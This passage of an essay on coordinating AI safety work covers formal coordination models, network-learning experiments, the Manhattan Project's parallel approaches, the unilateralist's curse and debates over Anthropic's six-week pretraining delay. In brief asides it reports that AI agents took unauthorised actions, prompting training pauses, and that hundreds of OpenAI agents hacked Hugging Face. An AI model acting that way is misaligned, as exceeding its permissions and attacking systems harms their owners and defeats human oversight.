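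The set also shows how quickly AI scenarios go out of date. It was last updated in April 2025. In its Plateau scenario, AI agents struggle with long tasks and progress has largely stalled by late 2026. But according to METR measurements cited by the Government Office for Science, the length of software tasks that leading models could complete about half the time rose from around 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026. Progress could still slow down later, but policymakers would need a new scenario for how that happens. Dated details are useful because they make it obvious when a scenario has failed.

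### Has anyone measured their effect on decisions?

Nobody seems to have measured whether any of these AI scenarios changed a decision. The Government Office for Science reports that departments have widely used its earlier scenarios, which remain in regular demand. This shows that officials find the scenarios worth having, but they might use them to improve a policy or to justify one they had already chosen. The Centre for Future Generations explains how its scenarios could help policymakers test their ideas, but that isn't evidence that they have.

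A government could test whether scenario planning helps fairly cheaply. When 20 policy teams are about to write plans that depend on AI, it could choose ten at random to work through scenarios first and give the other ten the same amount of time to discuss their plans without them. Every team would record its preferred policy beforehand. Reviewers who didn't know which teams had used the scenarios could then check whether each team had changed its policy, and whether its plan named any event that would make it change the policy again. Twenty teams would be enough to detect only a large effect, but the method's reputation would lead people to expect one.

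## When does tight coordination beat local adaptation?

Scenario planning can help one group choose work that suits several futures, but it doesn't show how closely two groups should coordinate. That depends on how much they lose if their work doesn't fit together. A very small mathematical model captures most of the trade-off between coordinating tightly and adapting locally.

Suppose a government wants independent tests of AI models. A laboratory is designing the tests, a policy group is drafting the inspectors' powers, and both expect an inspection to take six weeks. The laboratory then finds that its tests need more or less time than expected, and the policy group finds that lawmakers will allow more or less. Neither knows what the other has found. Each would like to act on its own finding, but tests that take nine weeks are little use under a law that allows four.

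### Two teams and one mismatch

Let t be the number of weeks by which a team's own circumstances favour departing from six, and let a be the number of weeks by which it does depart. The total loss is:

(a₁ − t₁)² + (a₂ − t₂)² + k(a₁ − a₂)²

The first two terms penalize ignoring local conditions, and the last penalizes mismatch. Squaring the gaps makes one large error worse than several small ones with the same total. The number k sets how much mismatch matters compared with a poor local fit. Suppose that t₁ and t₂ are independent and have mean zero and variance 1, so a typical surprise is about a week. Assume also that the teams can't talk after learning their own conditions.

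If both teams stick to a fixed plan of six weeks, they never mismatch, but each loses 1 on average by ignoring its own conditions, for a total of 2 whatever k is. If both adapt freely, each fits its own conditions perfectly, but the squared gap between them averages 2, so they lose 2k. Free adaptation beats the fixed plan only when k is below 1.

The teams can do better by agreeing that each will move only a fraction c of the way towards what its own conditions favour. The average loss is then 2(1 − c)² + 2kc². This is smallest when c = 1/(1 + k), where it equals 2k/(1 + k). When k is 3, each team moves a quarter of the way. A laboratory whose tests need four extra weeks would add one week, for a total of seven, and trim the tests to fit.

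| Arrangement | Average loss when mismatch is costly (k = 3) | Average loss when mismatch is cheap (k = 0.25) |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed plan | 2 | 2 |
| Free adaptation | 6 | 0.5 |
| Shared rule | 1.5 | 0.4 |
| Teams tell each other everything before deciding | 0.86 | 0.33 |

The best shared rule can't do worse than the fixed plan or free adaptation, because both are versions of the shared rule with c set to 0 or 1. It is a demanding kind of shared intent, because both teams have to know how much mismatch matters and trust each other to use the same rule.

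Teams may also get the rule wrong, as many of the company commanders in Shattuck's experiment misjudged what their commander wanted. Suppose each team's decision contains an independent error with variance v. The errors add 2v to the loss from poor local fit and 2kv to the loss from mismatch, so the shared rule loses a further 2(1 + k)v. When k is 3, this extra loss is 8v, and the fixed plan does better once v exceeds 0.0625, a typical error of only a quarter of a week. When k is 0.25, the fixed plan does better only once v exceeds 0.64, about ten times as much.

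The general threshold is 1/(1 + k)², which is also the variance of the adjustments that the rule calls for. A fixed plan is better once people's errors in adjusting are larger than the adjustments themselves. But this comparison favors the fixed plan because it assumes that people follow the plan without error. Shattuck's officers also disagreed about standard terms in their orders. If people misread plans as badly as they misread intents, the shared rule still does better.

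The plan itself may also be wrong. If six weeks is off by m for both teams, the fixed plan loses a further 2m². When k is 3 and v is 0.1, the shared rule loses 2.3 on average, so it does better than the fixed plan once m exceeds about 0.39. But if both teams adjust from the same mistaken six weeks, they correct only part of the error, and m has to reach about 0.59 before the rule does better.

### What economists add

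Larger organisations face the same trade-off. *Adaptive Organizations* (Dessein and Santos, 2006) models a firm that can either hold its employees to an agreed plan or let them adapt and rely on communication to keep their work compatible. In their model, with one task per team, each team should adapt to its local conditions by a fraction 1/(1 + k(n − 1)(1 − p)), where n is the number of teams and p is the chance that a message gets through. With two teams that can't communicate, this reduces to the shared rule above.

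With six teams that don't communicate and k at 3, the fraction falls to one sixteenth, so the best rule is almost the same as a fixed plan. If 90 percent of messages get through, the fraction rises to two fifths. A field with many interdependent groups therefore has to either communicate very well or leave little room for local judgement. Dessein and Santos find that firms tend to be either rigid or very adaptive, because good communication makes flexibility safer and flexibility makes communication more valuable. A firm that is only somewhat adaptive often does worse than either.

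They give an example from Kodak, where several groups started from the same basic camera design and developed different parts at the same time. Each group made improvements without telling the others, and the parts usually didn't fit together. Kodak could have banned the improvements, made the groups talk more, or given closely connected parts to one group. A single group can adapt the parts together but loses some of the benefits of specialising. In the inspection example, the last option would mean asking one organisation to write both the tests and the inspectors' procedures.

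Some evidence suggests that organisations behave this way. Dessein and Santos cite a study by Van de Ven, Delbecq and Koenig of 197 work units in an employment agency. Units with more uncertain tasks relied heavily on meetings and little on rules, and units with predictable tasks did the opposite. This finding doesn't show whether the units chose well.

Meetings also take time. *Rational Inattention and Organizational Focus* (Dessein, Galeotti and Santos, 2016) concludes that when attention is scarce, an organisation should coordinate only a few tasks through communication and run the rest according to a prearranged plan. An AI safety group that tried to keep up with every other group's work would have little time for its own.

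These models assume that everyone wants the same thing. *When Does Coordination Require Centralization?* (Alonso, Dessein and Matouschek, 2008) drops that assumption. In its model, two managers each care more about their own division's profits than about the other's, and nobody can check what they say about local conditions. Either headquarters listens to both managers and makes both decisions, or the managers talk to each other and each decides for their own division.

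Alonso and colleagues find that, when a firm's divisions are alike, centralising decisions at headquarters is better only if coordination is important and the division managers are also strongly biased toward their own divisions. If each manager gives their own division less than about 61 percent of the weight, letting the managers decide is better however important coordination is. Managers know that headquarters will impose a compromise, so they exaggerate their needs to pull it their way, and they exaggerate more as coordination becomes more important. When they deal with each other directly, they exaggerate less as coordination becomes more important, because each has more reason to listen and less to gain by overstating.

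In this example, who decides matters less than whether people talk and how far their interests agree. With k at 3 and managers who care only about their own divisions, the formulas give an average loss of 0.98 if headquarters decides and 1.07 if the managers do. If the managers give their own division 60 percent of the weight, both arrangements lose about 0.90. Even the selfish managers do much better than the two public-spirited teams that followed the shared rule without talking to each other and lost 1.5.

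Companies can change those interests. Until 1918, division managers at General Motors received a share of their own division's profits, regardless of how the rest of the company did. The company later set up committees where divisions could exchange information, and adopted a bonus plan that also rewarded managers for what they contributed to the whole corporation. Alfred Sloan, its long-time president, thought the bonuses had done almost as much as the committees to make decentralisation work. AI safety funders could reward a group for helping other groups succeed. Otherwise, applicants have the same reason to exaggerate to a funder as managers do to headquarters.

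The result also changes if one manager can decide first, because they can suit themselves and leave the other to adjust. Alonso and colleagues find that centralising is then better whenever coordination is important enough, even if the managers are only slightly biased. A frontier developer that releases a model before others have agreed on safeguards has a similar advantage. But headquarters in the paper's model wants the highest total profit, and a government racing a rival may not want the best overall outcome.

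### Chains, backups and parallel attempts

Groups also have to decide whether to divide one route to success between them or try several routes at once. If a plan has six necessary steps, and each has an 80 percent chance of success once the earlier ones have succeeded, the whole plan has a 26 percent chance (0.8⁶). Six independent attempts at the whole problem, each with only a 10 percent chance, have a 47 percent chance of producing at least one success (1 − 0.9⁶). Several unlikely attempts can therefore have a better chance than one plan whose steps each look likely to work. But if each attempt had a 4 percent chance, the chance of at least one success would be only 22 percent, lower than the single plan's.

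The benefit of making several attempts also depends on their being independent. Suppose six attempts all rely on one assumption that has a 50 percent chance of being true, and each has a 20 percent chance of success if it is. For instance, six methods of monitoring AI models might all assume that a model's written reasoning reflects what it is doing. Each method still has a 10 percent chance overall, so a grant-maker assessing them one by one would see no difference from six independent methods. But the chance of at least one success falls from 47 percent to 37 percent (0.5 × (1 − 0.8⁶)), and adding more attempts that rely on the same assumption could never raise it above 50 percent.

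Funders may then do best to test the assumption before funding the six attempts. If it holds, there is a 74 percent chance that at least one attempt will succeed. Otherwise, they can spend the money on something else.

A chain can also include parallel attempts at each step. Suppose the field knows the six steps that success requires and has enough people for 12 projects, each with an 80 percent chance of success. If it splits into two camps, each with its own version of the whole chain, there is a 46 percent chance that at least one camp succeeds. If it follows one chain with an independent backup for every step, each step has a 96 percent chance of success and the whole chain has a 78 percent chance (0.96⁶).

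The same 12 projects do much better in the second arrangement because any working version of one step can connect to any working version of the next. This requires the groups to agree on how the steps fit together, much as Coast Guard crews could work with each other's equipment, and to have the right six steps. If they have all overlooked a seventh, the backups won't help, but a rival camp with a different outline might have noticed it.

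### Can researchers share too much?

Researchers who immediately hear about every result may all abandon a good idea. The philosopher Kevin Zollman (2007) simulated a small community of scientists choosing between an old method that works half the time and a new one that works 50.1 percent of the time. The scientists don't know whether the new method is slightly better or slightly worse. Each uses whichever method looks more promising, and learns from their own results and those of the colleagues they are in touch with.

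If every scientist hears every result, a run of bad luck with the new method can persuade the whole community to drop it, and nobody then collects the evidence that would correct the mistake. If each scientist hears from only two neighbours, a few are likely to continue with the new method long enough to show that it works. Zollman found that communities with fewer links were slower to agree but more often right.

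Something similar happened in medicine. In 1954 a gastroenterologist named Palmer studied stomach biopsies from more than 1,000 patients and reported that no bacteria could live in the stomach. He had used a stain that doesn't show the ulcer-causing species well. Most researchers then gave up on the idea that bacteria cause stomach ulcers. Robin Warren and Barry Marshall revived it about 30 years later, and won a Nobel Prize in 2005 for showing it was right.

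But this effect may be uncommon. Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, reran the simulations with a much wider range of settings. They found that having fewer links helped only when learning was especially hard, because there were few researchers, they gathered little data at a time, and the methods were almost equally good. In easier conditions, it slowed everyone down. Parts of AI safety may be this hard, since only a handful of teams work on some questions and their results can be difficult to interpret. That is a reason to protect a few dissenting projects, but a weak reason to keep results from colleagues.

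Experiments with people have produced opposite results. *Collaborative learning in networks* reports 256 online experiments in which groups of 16 people searched for the best solution to a complex problem. Groups did better when information spread quickly, even though the problem had features that should have favoured slower spread.

Brackbill and Centola (2020), in *Impact of network structure on collective learning*, found the reverse in eight contests between groups of data scientists. The 180 participants chose which variables to put in a statistical model, for example to predict a company's weekly sales. In each contest, everyone in one group was linked to every other member and saw the four best solutions so far, while people in the other group saw only the work of four neighbours.

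After the first round, the average solution in the fully linked groups was 69 percent better, because people had copied the best answer available. By the end of the 15 rounds, the sparsely linked groups had won all eight contests. Four of them found the best possible solution, while none of the fully linked groups did. Both groups in each pair began with the same set of solutions, and their members explored equally often. But fairly good answers spread more slowly in the sparsely linked groups, so those groups kept a wider variety of solutions to build on.

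The design of this experiment made copying especially dangerous. Participants could change only one variable at a time, and the software undid any change that made things worse. Someone who had copied a fairly good solution could therefore find it very hard to move from it to a better one.

How people use their contacts seems to explain much of the conflict. Barkoczi and Galesic (2016), in *Social learning strategies modify the effect of network structure on group performance*, show that sparse networks are better if people copy the most successful person they know, and dense ones are better if people copy the most common solution. Akçakır, Lang and Lamberson (2025), in *Copy or collaborate?*, also simulated people who suggest possible next steps to each other instead of copying. Sparse networks worked better when people mostly copied, and dense networks worked better when they mostly exchanged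 suggestions. Groups could get the benefits of both by exchanging suggestions first and copying later.

This evidence comes mostly from simulations, but the advice is easy to follow. AI safety groups could share methods, data and objections widely from the start, and wait to rank each other's approaches until several have produced results. Some supporters of a single plan favour a "king of the hill" rule, which would instead put one leading plan in front of everyone from the beginning.

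### The bomb project's backups

*The strategy of parallel approaches in projects with unforeseeable uncertainty* (Lenfle, 2011) examines how the Manhattan Project's leaders managed several approaches to the atomic bomb at once. They started with very little idea of what they would need. In October 1942 General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, asked its scientists how accurately they had estimated the amount of nuclear material needed for a bomb. He expected them to be within 25 or 50 percent, but they told him they were probably within a factor of ten. Groves compared himself to a caterer who has to prepare for between ten and a thousand guests.

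He couldn't write a reliable plan on that basis, and the fear that Germany would get a bomb first left no time to try approaches one at a time. So the project developed two materials, uranium-235 and plutonium, and two main bomb designs. The "gun" design fired one piece of material into another. The "implosion" design used explosives to crush a ball of plutonium, and only a small group worked on it at first, as a backup. All these routes depended on a nuclear chain reaction being possible. Enrico Fermi's team produced one in December 1942, early enough for the project to change course if the experiment had failed.

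By the summer of 1944, the Manhattan Project had found that new samples of plutonium were so unstable that a plutonium gun would never work. The gun design still suited uranium, but no enrichment method had reached the level the bomb needed. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the Los Alamos laboratory, reorganised it around implosion in two weeks. A small backup effort on implosion had already produced enough results to make this worth trying, and the team successfully tested an implosion bomb in July 1945.

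The leaders dealt with the uranium problem by using competing enrichment processes in sequence. Oppenheimer suggested that thermal diffusion, which the project had earlier passed over, could slightly enrich uranium for the other plants to process further. Groves gave a contractor 90 days to build the new plant. By April 1945 the project had settled on the best order, with thermal diffusion first, gaseous diffusion next and electromagnetic separation last. Lenfle argues that earlier writers, who treated the project as a race between rival solutions, had missed this use of the processes together. Parallel attempts can become more valuable when someone is looking for ways to combine them.

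Central authority helped the Manhattan Project a great deal, since Groves could order a new plant and Oppenheimer could move hundreds of people to a different problem. The project also had enormous resources and a clear test of success, and people remember it because it worked. AI safety has no equivalent of a test explosion to show everyone that a method is good enough.

The Manhattan Project isn't a model for every large programme. *When Project Management Meets Design Theory* (Lenfle, Le Masson and Weil, 2016) contrasts it with Polaris, the US Navy's submarine missile programme, whose managers concentrated on controlling the design process. The paper attributes the difference to how each project's existing knowledge was structured. The Manhattan Project also doesn't justify funding every idea. RAND economists who studied military research in the 1950s concluded that the benefit of extra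 attempts falls quickly after three or four.

### Which AI safety tasks need to match?

Nobody has measured k for AI safety work, so ranking tasks by k is a matter of judgement. Tasks that Jay Bailey calls bridges generally have a high k and those he calls walls have a low one, but many tasks have elements of both.

| Task | What happens if groups act differently | Cost of mismatch | What they should settle together |
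|---|---|---|---|
| Pausing the training of frontier models | Companies that stop lose ground to those that continue | High | The start date, what counts as training and how to check |
| Revealing a serious flaw in AI safeguards | The first to publish exposes everyone who hasn't fixed it | High | The publication date and who gets an early warning |
| Writing a testing law and the tests for it | Inspectors can't finish the tests in the time they have | High where the two meet | The length of inspections and access to models |
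| Reporting AI incidents | Nobody can compare or add up the reports | High for the format, low for the investigations | Definitions and a common form |
| Campaigning for regulation in several countries | Some laws conflict, but each country needs its own arguments | Moderate | The main aims and a few technical terms |
| Looking for new ways to align AI | Some methods may work where others fail | Low | Tests for comparing the results |

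Misunderstanding does the most damage in tasks where mismatch is also very harmful. If one company in a pause thinks that small experiments are allowed and another thinks they aren't, each may accuse the other of cheating. A short statement of purpose won't prevent that, so the companies need a detailed text, even though some of its details will be wrong. They also need a quick way to talk when a case comes up that the text doesn't cover.

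Talking is easier among a few groups than among many. Five companies that know about a serious flaw can hold a daily call until they have fixed it, and delay making it public if one of them needs longer. A hundred groups lobbying in different countries can't coordinate like that, and would do better to agree on a few definitions and otherwise work separately.

A task can also need more coordination as it progresses. Researchers looking for a new alignment method lose little by working independently, but once developers start to adopt one, they will need compatible tests and auditors who know what to look for. Mismatches then do more harm, and people who have enjoyed their independence may resist coordinating.

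Even when mismatches between projects do little harm, someone still needs to look at the whole set. A funder that supports six alignment methods could ask each team which assumptions, if false, would make its method fail. If the same assumption appeared in all six answers, the funder could pay for a seventh team that doesn't rely on it.

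## Can shared intent work in a field with no commander?

Mission command, in which army commanders let subordinates choose their own methods, depends on more than its seven principles. Commanders must also be able to reassign or dismiss those subordinates, one authority must set the aim, people must have trained together, and everyone must serve the same purpose whether or not they would have chosen it. The AI safety field doesn't fully meet any of these conditions.

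Shared training is the condition for shared intent that the AI safety field comes closest to meeting. Many people enter the field through the same fellowships and read the same papers and forums, so they share a vocabulary. But the officers in Shattuck's experiment had much more training in common, and only about a third to a half of their decisions matched their commander's intent. People in AI safety should expect to misunderstand each other at least as often.

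The power to remove people belongs to employers, including the companies that safety researchers may need to restrain. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three of its safety staff. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni told the company's oversight bodies that they had followed its working norms, which had encouraged them to consult independent safety organisations. They said their former colleagues were now afraid to speak. This is their account, and they acknowledged that other versions were circulating. A safety researcher may serve the field's purpose by telling outsiders something an employer would rather keep quiet. The employer can then dismiss the researcher, and nobody in the field can dismiss the employer. Armies rarely face this problem in the same form.

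### Who could stand in for a commander?

Funders can decide which independent groups grow and which close. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has long been the field's largest philanthropic funder, and most of its money comes from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, another leading donor, were both early investors in Anthropic. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, now works at Anthropic, as does Joe Carlsmith, who left the funder in 2025. A group that considers Anthropic harmful might reasonably worry about saying so in a grant application, though none of these ties shows that anyone has misused their influence.

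Governments have also begun to fund the field. Canada and Germany committed more than $200 million to LawZero, the nonprofit that Bengio founded in 2025 to build safer AI. This makes the field less dependent on a few donors, although all the money is for one organisation.

Large employers can coordinate their own staff. Anthropic may employ most of the field's technical talent, partly because people followed the informal plan of 2024. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) worried that this concentration could cause groupthink, make people less willing to criticise the company, and leave too much depending on one organisation. He joined anyway because he thought he could do more good there by helping to design the character of Claude, the company's AI model. He only had to decide where he himself should work, and someone in charge of the whole field might have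 placed him elsewhere.

Professional norms can influence companies that compete for the same people. Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that when recruits join because of one of the company's safety practices, he asks them to tell the employers they turned down. He says those employers almost always become much more interested in the practice after a few recruits do this. The method needs no central authority, but it has little effect on a company that can fill its jobs without such recruits.

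Governments are the only substitute for a commander that can compel a developer to do anything, and they don't necessarily share the field's aims. In a 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin, Karnofsky said he saw no way to reach very low risk without government policy, but he thought companies were much easier to influence. At Open Philanthropy he had seen animal welfare campaigners win pledges from food companies after small protests, while every line of a proposed law would have led to a fight. Pressuring companies works best for cheap measures, and slowing down AI development is expensive.

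### Does the field share an intent?

Three public statements show how much people in and around the field agree on. The Center for AI Safety organised the *Statement on AI Risk* in 2023, and the Future of Life Institute organised the *Statement on Superintelligence* in October 2025. Employees of frontier companies published *Pacing the Frontier* in July 2026.

| Statement | What signatories agreed | What they left open |
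|---|---|---|
| Extinction risk, 2023 | Reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war | How to reduce it, and whether to go on building more capable AI |
| Superintelligence, October 2025 | Nobody should develop superintelligence without broad scientific consensus that it is safe and strong public support | Who would enforce the ban, and how anyone would measure consensus or support |
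| Pacing, July 2026 | The US government should support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of AI development | When to use the tools, and who would slow down |

People with very different strategies signed the one-sentence 2023 statement. They included Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, who had become leading critics of the AI race, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, whose companies were competing in it. Bengio and Hinton also signed the 2025 statement, but the three company heads were not among its initial signatories.

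That split is between purpose and limits. A shared intent needs both, and the 2023 statement has only a purpose. The 2025 statement adds a limit, a ban on one way of pursuing AI's benefits until two conditions hold. In November 2026 Amodei still called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He argued that authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, that the benefits are great, and that companies can build it safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Someone can hold all these views and sincerely want to prevent extinction.

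*Pacing the Frontier* won support inside the companies by calling only for the ability to slow down, without having signatories promise to use it. Its 1,171 signatories included the chief scientist of OpenAI and a co-founder of Anthropic. Korbak and colleagues count 394 OpenAI employees, about a third of the signatories.

Such a statement can still help people coordinate. John Schulman, the chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed partly to establish "common knowledge" that companies might need ways to coordinate. An engineer who privately wants to slow down learns that more than a thousand people at rival companies are worried too, and that they all know it. But people can know they share a worry without knowing what to do about it. Soldiers serve a commander's intent even if they would have worded it differently, whereas the organisers of a voluntary statement have to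 persuade each person who signs it, so they are tempted to leave out whatever would divide the signatories.

### Should safety researchers leave the companies?

Bengio's open letter of October 2026 asked people at the frontier companies to leave if they put safety first. He argued that the companies' safety work wasn't slowing a dangerous race enough and sometimes conflicted with their main goal of making the next model easier to ship. He rejected the idea that any company or country had to reach self-improving AI before its rivals, because none of them was ready to build it safely. He accepted that people had real reasons to stay, including access to far more information and resources than outsiders have. Bengio had an interest in the outcome, since he was recruiting for LawZero.

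People who work at the companies had already published their reasons for doing so. Carlsmith joined Anthropic even though he thinks the technology has at least a 10 percent chance of destroying humanity's future. He also thinks that no company has an adequate plan for superintelligence, and that a wiser world wouldn't allow any of them to build it. Bengio would probably agree with most of this. But Carlsmith expects Anthropic to do some useful things that only a frontier company can, such as trying out safety practices and sharing credible evidence of danger. He thinks the industry would be worse without Anthropic, and that a person can do good work inside a company that does more harm than good overall.

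Karnofsky told Wiblin that if everyone who shared his fears stayed away from AI companies, progress would slow only slightly, because the remaining companies would take the investment and much of the talent. He has a large financial stake in Anthropic, since his wife is its president and one of its founders.

Both sides want to avoid a catastrophe and think the companies are taking too much risk. They give opposite advice largely because they disagree about what would happen if safety-minded staff left.

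Events since Karnofsky's interview have weakened part of his case. He said the race was not a coordination problem, since too many companies had no wish to slow down. *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reported that by September 2026 the heads of frontier companies were calling for a slowdown. Amodei and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, then gave speeches at the UN Security Council that Bengio described as very similar to his own. Calling for a slowdown commits a company to little, but the race among the leading American companies now looks more like a coordination problem than it did. Karnofsky had accepted that in a coordination problem people should act as they would want others like them to act, which would make racing harder to justify.

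A few weeks after Bengio's letter, Scott Alexander, who contributed to Plan A, defended staying. *Against SURA* (Alexander, 2026) criticises the "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness" view that careful companies should stop regardless of what their rivals do and that careful employees should quit. Alexander wants people to work for a global pause but also to prepare for failure. If the race continues, careful companies could pause together for as long as their lead lasted and use very advanced AI to study alignment just before rivals caught up. This backup needs strong safety teams at the leading companies, so mass resignations would ruin it. It also needs a company that will give up its lead when the time comes. Carlsmith thought Anthropic might one day have to drop out of the race, and wished he were more confident that it would.

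Researchers who leave AI companies and those who stay can also support each other. Jacob Coxon, who had worked on training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned in September 2026 and accused both companies of gambling with people's lives. Antonin (2026) reports in *Good people refuse to do bad things* that the announcement drew more than 115 million views. Evan Hubinger, who still worked on alignment at Anthropic, publicly agreed that AI could kill everyone and put the chance above 10 percent within a decade. He thought the company was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. The warning was harder to dismiss because it came from both a researcher who had given up unvested shares to speak and one who had stayed.

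Outside investigators also need contacts inside the companies. Benton left Anthropic to join METR, which had recently investigated how hundreds of OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face. METR's technical contact at OpenAI for that investigation was Korbak, one of the three people OpenAI later dismissed. METR can gain people who know how the companies work when some safety-minded employees follow Bengio's advice, but if all of them did, it would find it harder to learn what had happened inside a company.

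The field therefore probably needs people both inside and outside the companies, but no one decides how many work in each place. A commander could move people out if the companies had too many. Researchers decide individually, and those who leave may have to give up valuable shares, so their choices are likely to favour staying.

### When one mistake is enough

A single group can publish a way around AI safeguards or release the weights of a dangerous model without anyone's permission. Such actions are much harder to undo than choosing the wrong job, which people can usually change.

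The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg described this problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse* (2016). Suppose several well-meaning groups can each take the same step, and each estimates, with some error, whether it would do more good than harm. The step will happen if any one group favours it, so a harmful step becomes more likely as the number of groups grows. If ten groups each have an independent 5 percent chance of wrongly judging a harmful step good, the chance that at least one takes it is about 40 percent (1 − 0.95¹⁰).

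The philosophers suggest several remedies. Groups can share their evidence and reasoning before anyone acts. A group that favours a step nobody else has taken can treat the others' restraint as evidence that it has made a mistake. Groups can also agree to follow a collective decision, such as a majority vote, even when they disagree with it.

All of these remedies can also block good ideas. Suppose another step would do good but is so unusual that each of the ten groups has only a 30 percent chance of recognising its benefit. The table compares three rules for deciding whether to act.

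| Who has to favour the step | Chance that the harmful step happens | Chance that the good step happens |
|---|---|---|
| Any one group | 40% | 97% |
| Any two groups | 9% | 85% |
| At least six of the ten | Less than 0.001% | 5% |

In this example, requiring a second opinion removes nearly four fifths of the danger and loses about an eighth of the benefit. A majority vote prevents almost every harmful step, but also nearly every good one. The field could therefore require a second opinion for irreversible steps and leave groups free to do everything else. The second opinion should come from a group with different funders and assumptions, because groups that share a mistaken belief will probably approve the same harmful step.

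Bostrom and colleagues' argument also applies when any one participant can spoil a joint effort. If a pause needs all ten developers and each has an independent 5 percent chance of wrongly refusing, the pause has about a 40 percent chance of failing.

Developers can also take the most dangerous steps, and commercial pressure may make their mistakes more likely. If five developers each had an independent 20 percent chance of wrongly believing that their next system was safe, the chance that at least one made this mistake would be 67 percent. Bengio reports that each American company claims to be the only one that would use self-improving AI morally, and at most one of them can be right. Safety groups can agree to seek second opinions from one another, but they can't make a developer wait for one.

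### Anthropic's six-week delay

One developer's mistake can increase the danger much more than one developer's caution reduces it. On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining (the first and longest stage of training) for its next model by at least six weeks. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights from theft. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the relevant passage. Anthropic and OpenAI had both paused some training earlier in the year after their agents took unauthorised actions (Nolan, 2026, in Fortune), but Amodei said that no incident had prompted this delay.

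Amodei argues for acting alone because he thinks the risk from AI depends on how companies build it. In what he calls a "race to the top", a company that builds AI carefully can publish its methods, attract good staff and push its rivals to copy it. He admits that this works best for a company in the lead, and that being in the lead also speeds up the whole field. *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which he published in September, concluded that investing in safety was no longer enough and that companies had to improve their models more slowly. In November he called six weeks a very substantial delay, because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

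Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, gives the AI Futures Project's estimate that the six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, or about 5 to 7 percent of its length. The group thinks the true figure is slightly higher. The effect is small mainly because Anthropic's other research continues while the training run waits. Amodei was describing something different, how the delay might hurt Anthropic in the race, so both could be right.

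Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to improve later ones. Lifland considers this more useful. If the wait applied for as long as AI was speeding up its own development, the group predicts it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. Amodei wants a law requiring companies to wait 60 to 90 days. The group estimates this would delay the first milestone by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months.

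The group thinks even that falls far short of what is necessary. It expects making superintelligence safe to require slowing down for many years, and the United States isn't that far ahead of China, so an international agreement is probably necessary. The group would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and resume only if negotiations failed. Amodei is more optimistic about how quickly people can make AI safe, which explains much of the disagreement.

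One reader of StanislavKrym's post defended Anthropic's refusal to stop alone, arguing that stopping would be a bad bet if AI had an 80 percent chance of turning out well with Anthropic in front and a 60 percent chance with a rival in front. The percentages are guesses, and staff at every other company could make similar guesses in their own favour. Outsiders also can't easily tell whether the delay was real. Another reader questioned it, since Anthropic might simply have finished training one set of models and moved its computers to the next stage of work.

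The delay may therefore help mainly as an example to others. Amodei notes that after Anthropic committed to giving outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, a White House accord recommended similar steps for the whole industry. He can't show that one caused the other, and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is a less encouraging precedent. Rivals copied it within months, but mostly in weaker forms, and Anthropic later loosened its own.

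### Owners, standards and reviews

Groups can coordinate more closely without creating a commander, and they could start by naming an owner for each important gap. Psychologists have found that people are often less likely to help in an emergency when others are present, partly because each feels less responsible. Groups that all know about a gap may behave the same way. Karnofsky gave Wiblin a list of 39 projects he wanted to see happen, but a list doesn't make anyone responsible for them. *Path to Victory* mentions a more ambitious idea, the "general manager", who would take responsibility for a whole problem and have substantial resources to deal with it. The ChatGPT-generated critique that Leong appended to the essay suggests mapping who owns each problem and publishing criteria for what counts as covering it.

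For example, a public list might include the lack of safety tests suited to Chinese developers' models. One laboratory would agree to take responsibility for this gap for six months. It would have to find out who was working on the tests and tell funders if nobody was, but it wouldn't have to do all the work itself or have any power to give orders. The gap would count as covered once two Chinese developers had used the tests. After six months, the laboratory would have to renew its commitment or give up the role. Without a deadline, giving one laboratory responsibility could make matters worse, because other groups would stay away from the problem even after that laboratory had quietly abandoned it.

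Common standards would help most where work passes between organisations. Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI for clear procedures on working with outside experts. If several companies adopted the same procedures, their staff would know in advance what they could share with an organisation such as METR, and a company would find it harder to punish someone for following the procedures. If evaluators inside different companies also defined a serious incident the same way, governments could compare their findings.

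Reviewers from other organisations could check whether the owners' claims are true. They have less reason to protect the owners' reputations, but may still depend on the same funder. Reviews also take time from people with their own projects, so it makes sense to save them for gaps where a false sense of security would do the most harm.

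## Can a plan be written to change as events unfold?

The people who followed the informal plan of 2024 had not agreed on when to reconsider it. Planners in defence, water supply and flood protection also make decisions whose effects last longer than anyone can forecast, and they have methods for deciding in advance what would make them change course.

### Finding the assumptions that matter

James Dewar and colleagues at RAND developed assumption-based planning for the US Army as the Cold War was ending. Planners start with an existing plan and list what has to be true for it to work. An assumption is "load-bearing" if the plan would have to change substantially without it, and "vulnerable" if something could plausibly make it false during the plan's lifetime. Planners concentrate on assumptions that are both. For each one, they choose a signpost that would show it failing, a shaping action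 to make failure less likely, and a hedging action to prepare in case it fails.

Plan A in *AI 2040*, for example, assumes that nobody can train a leading model on scattered computers. As a signpost, planners might agree to reconsider if the largest model trained this way grew from about 0.1 percent of a frontier model's scale to 1 percent. As a shaping action, regulators could restrict the techniques involved. As a hedge, researchers could look for ways to detect secret training without counting chips.

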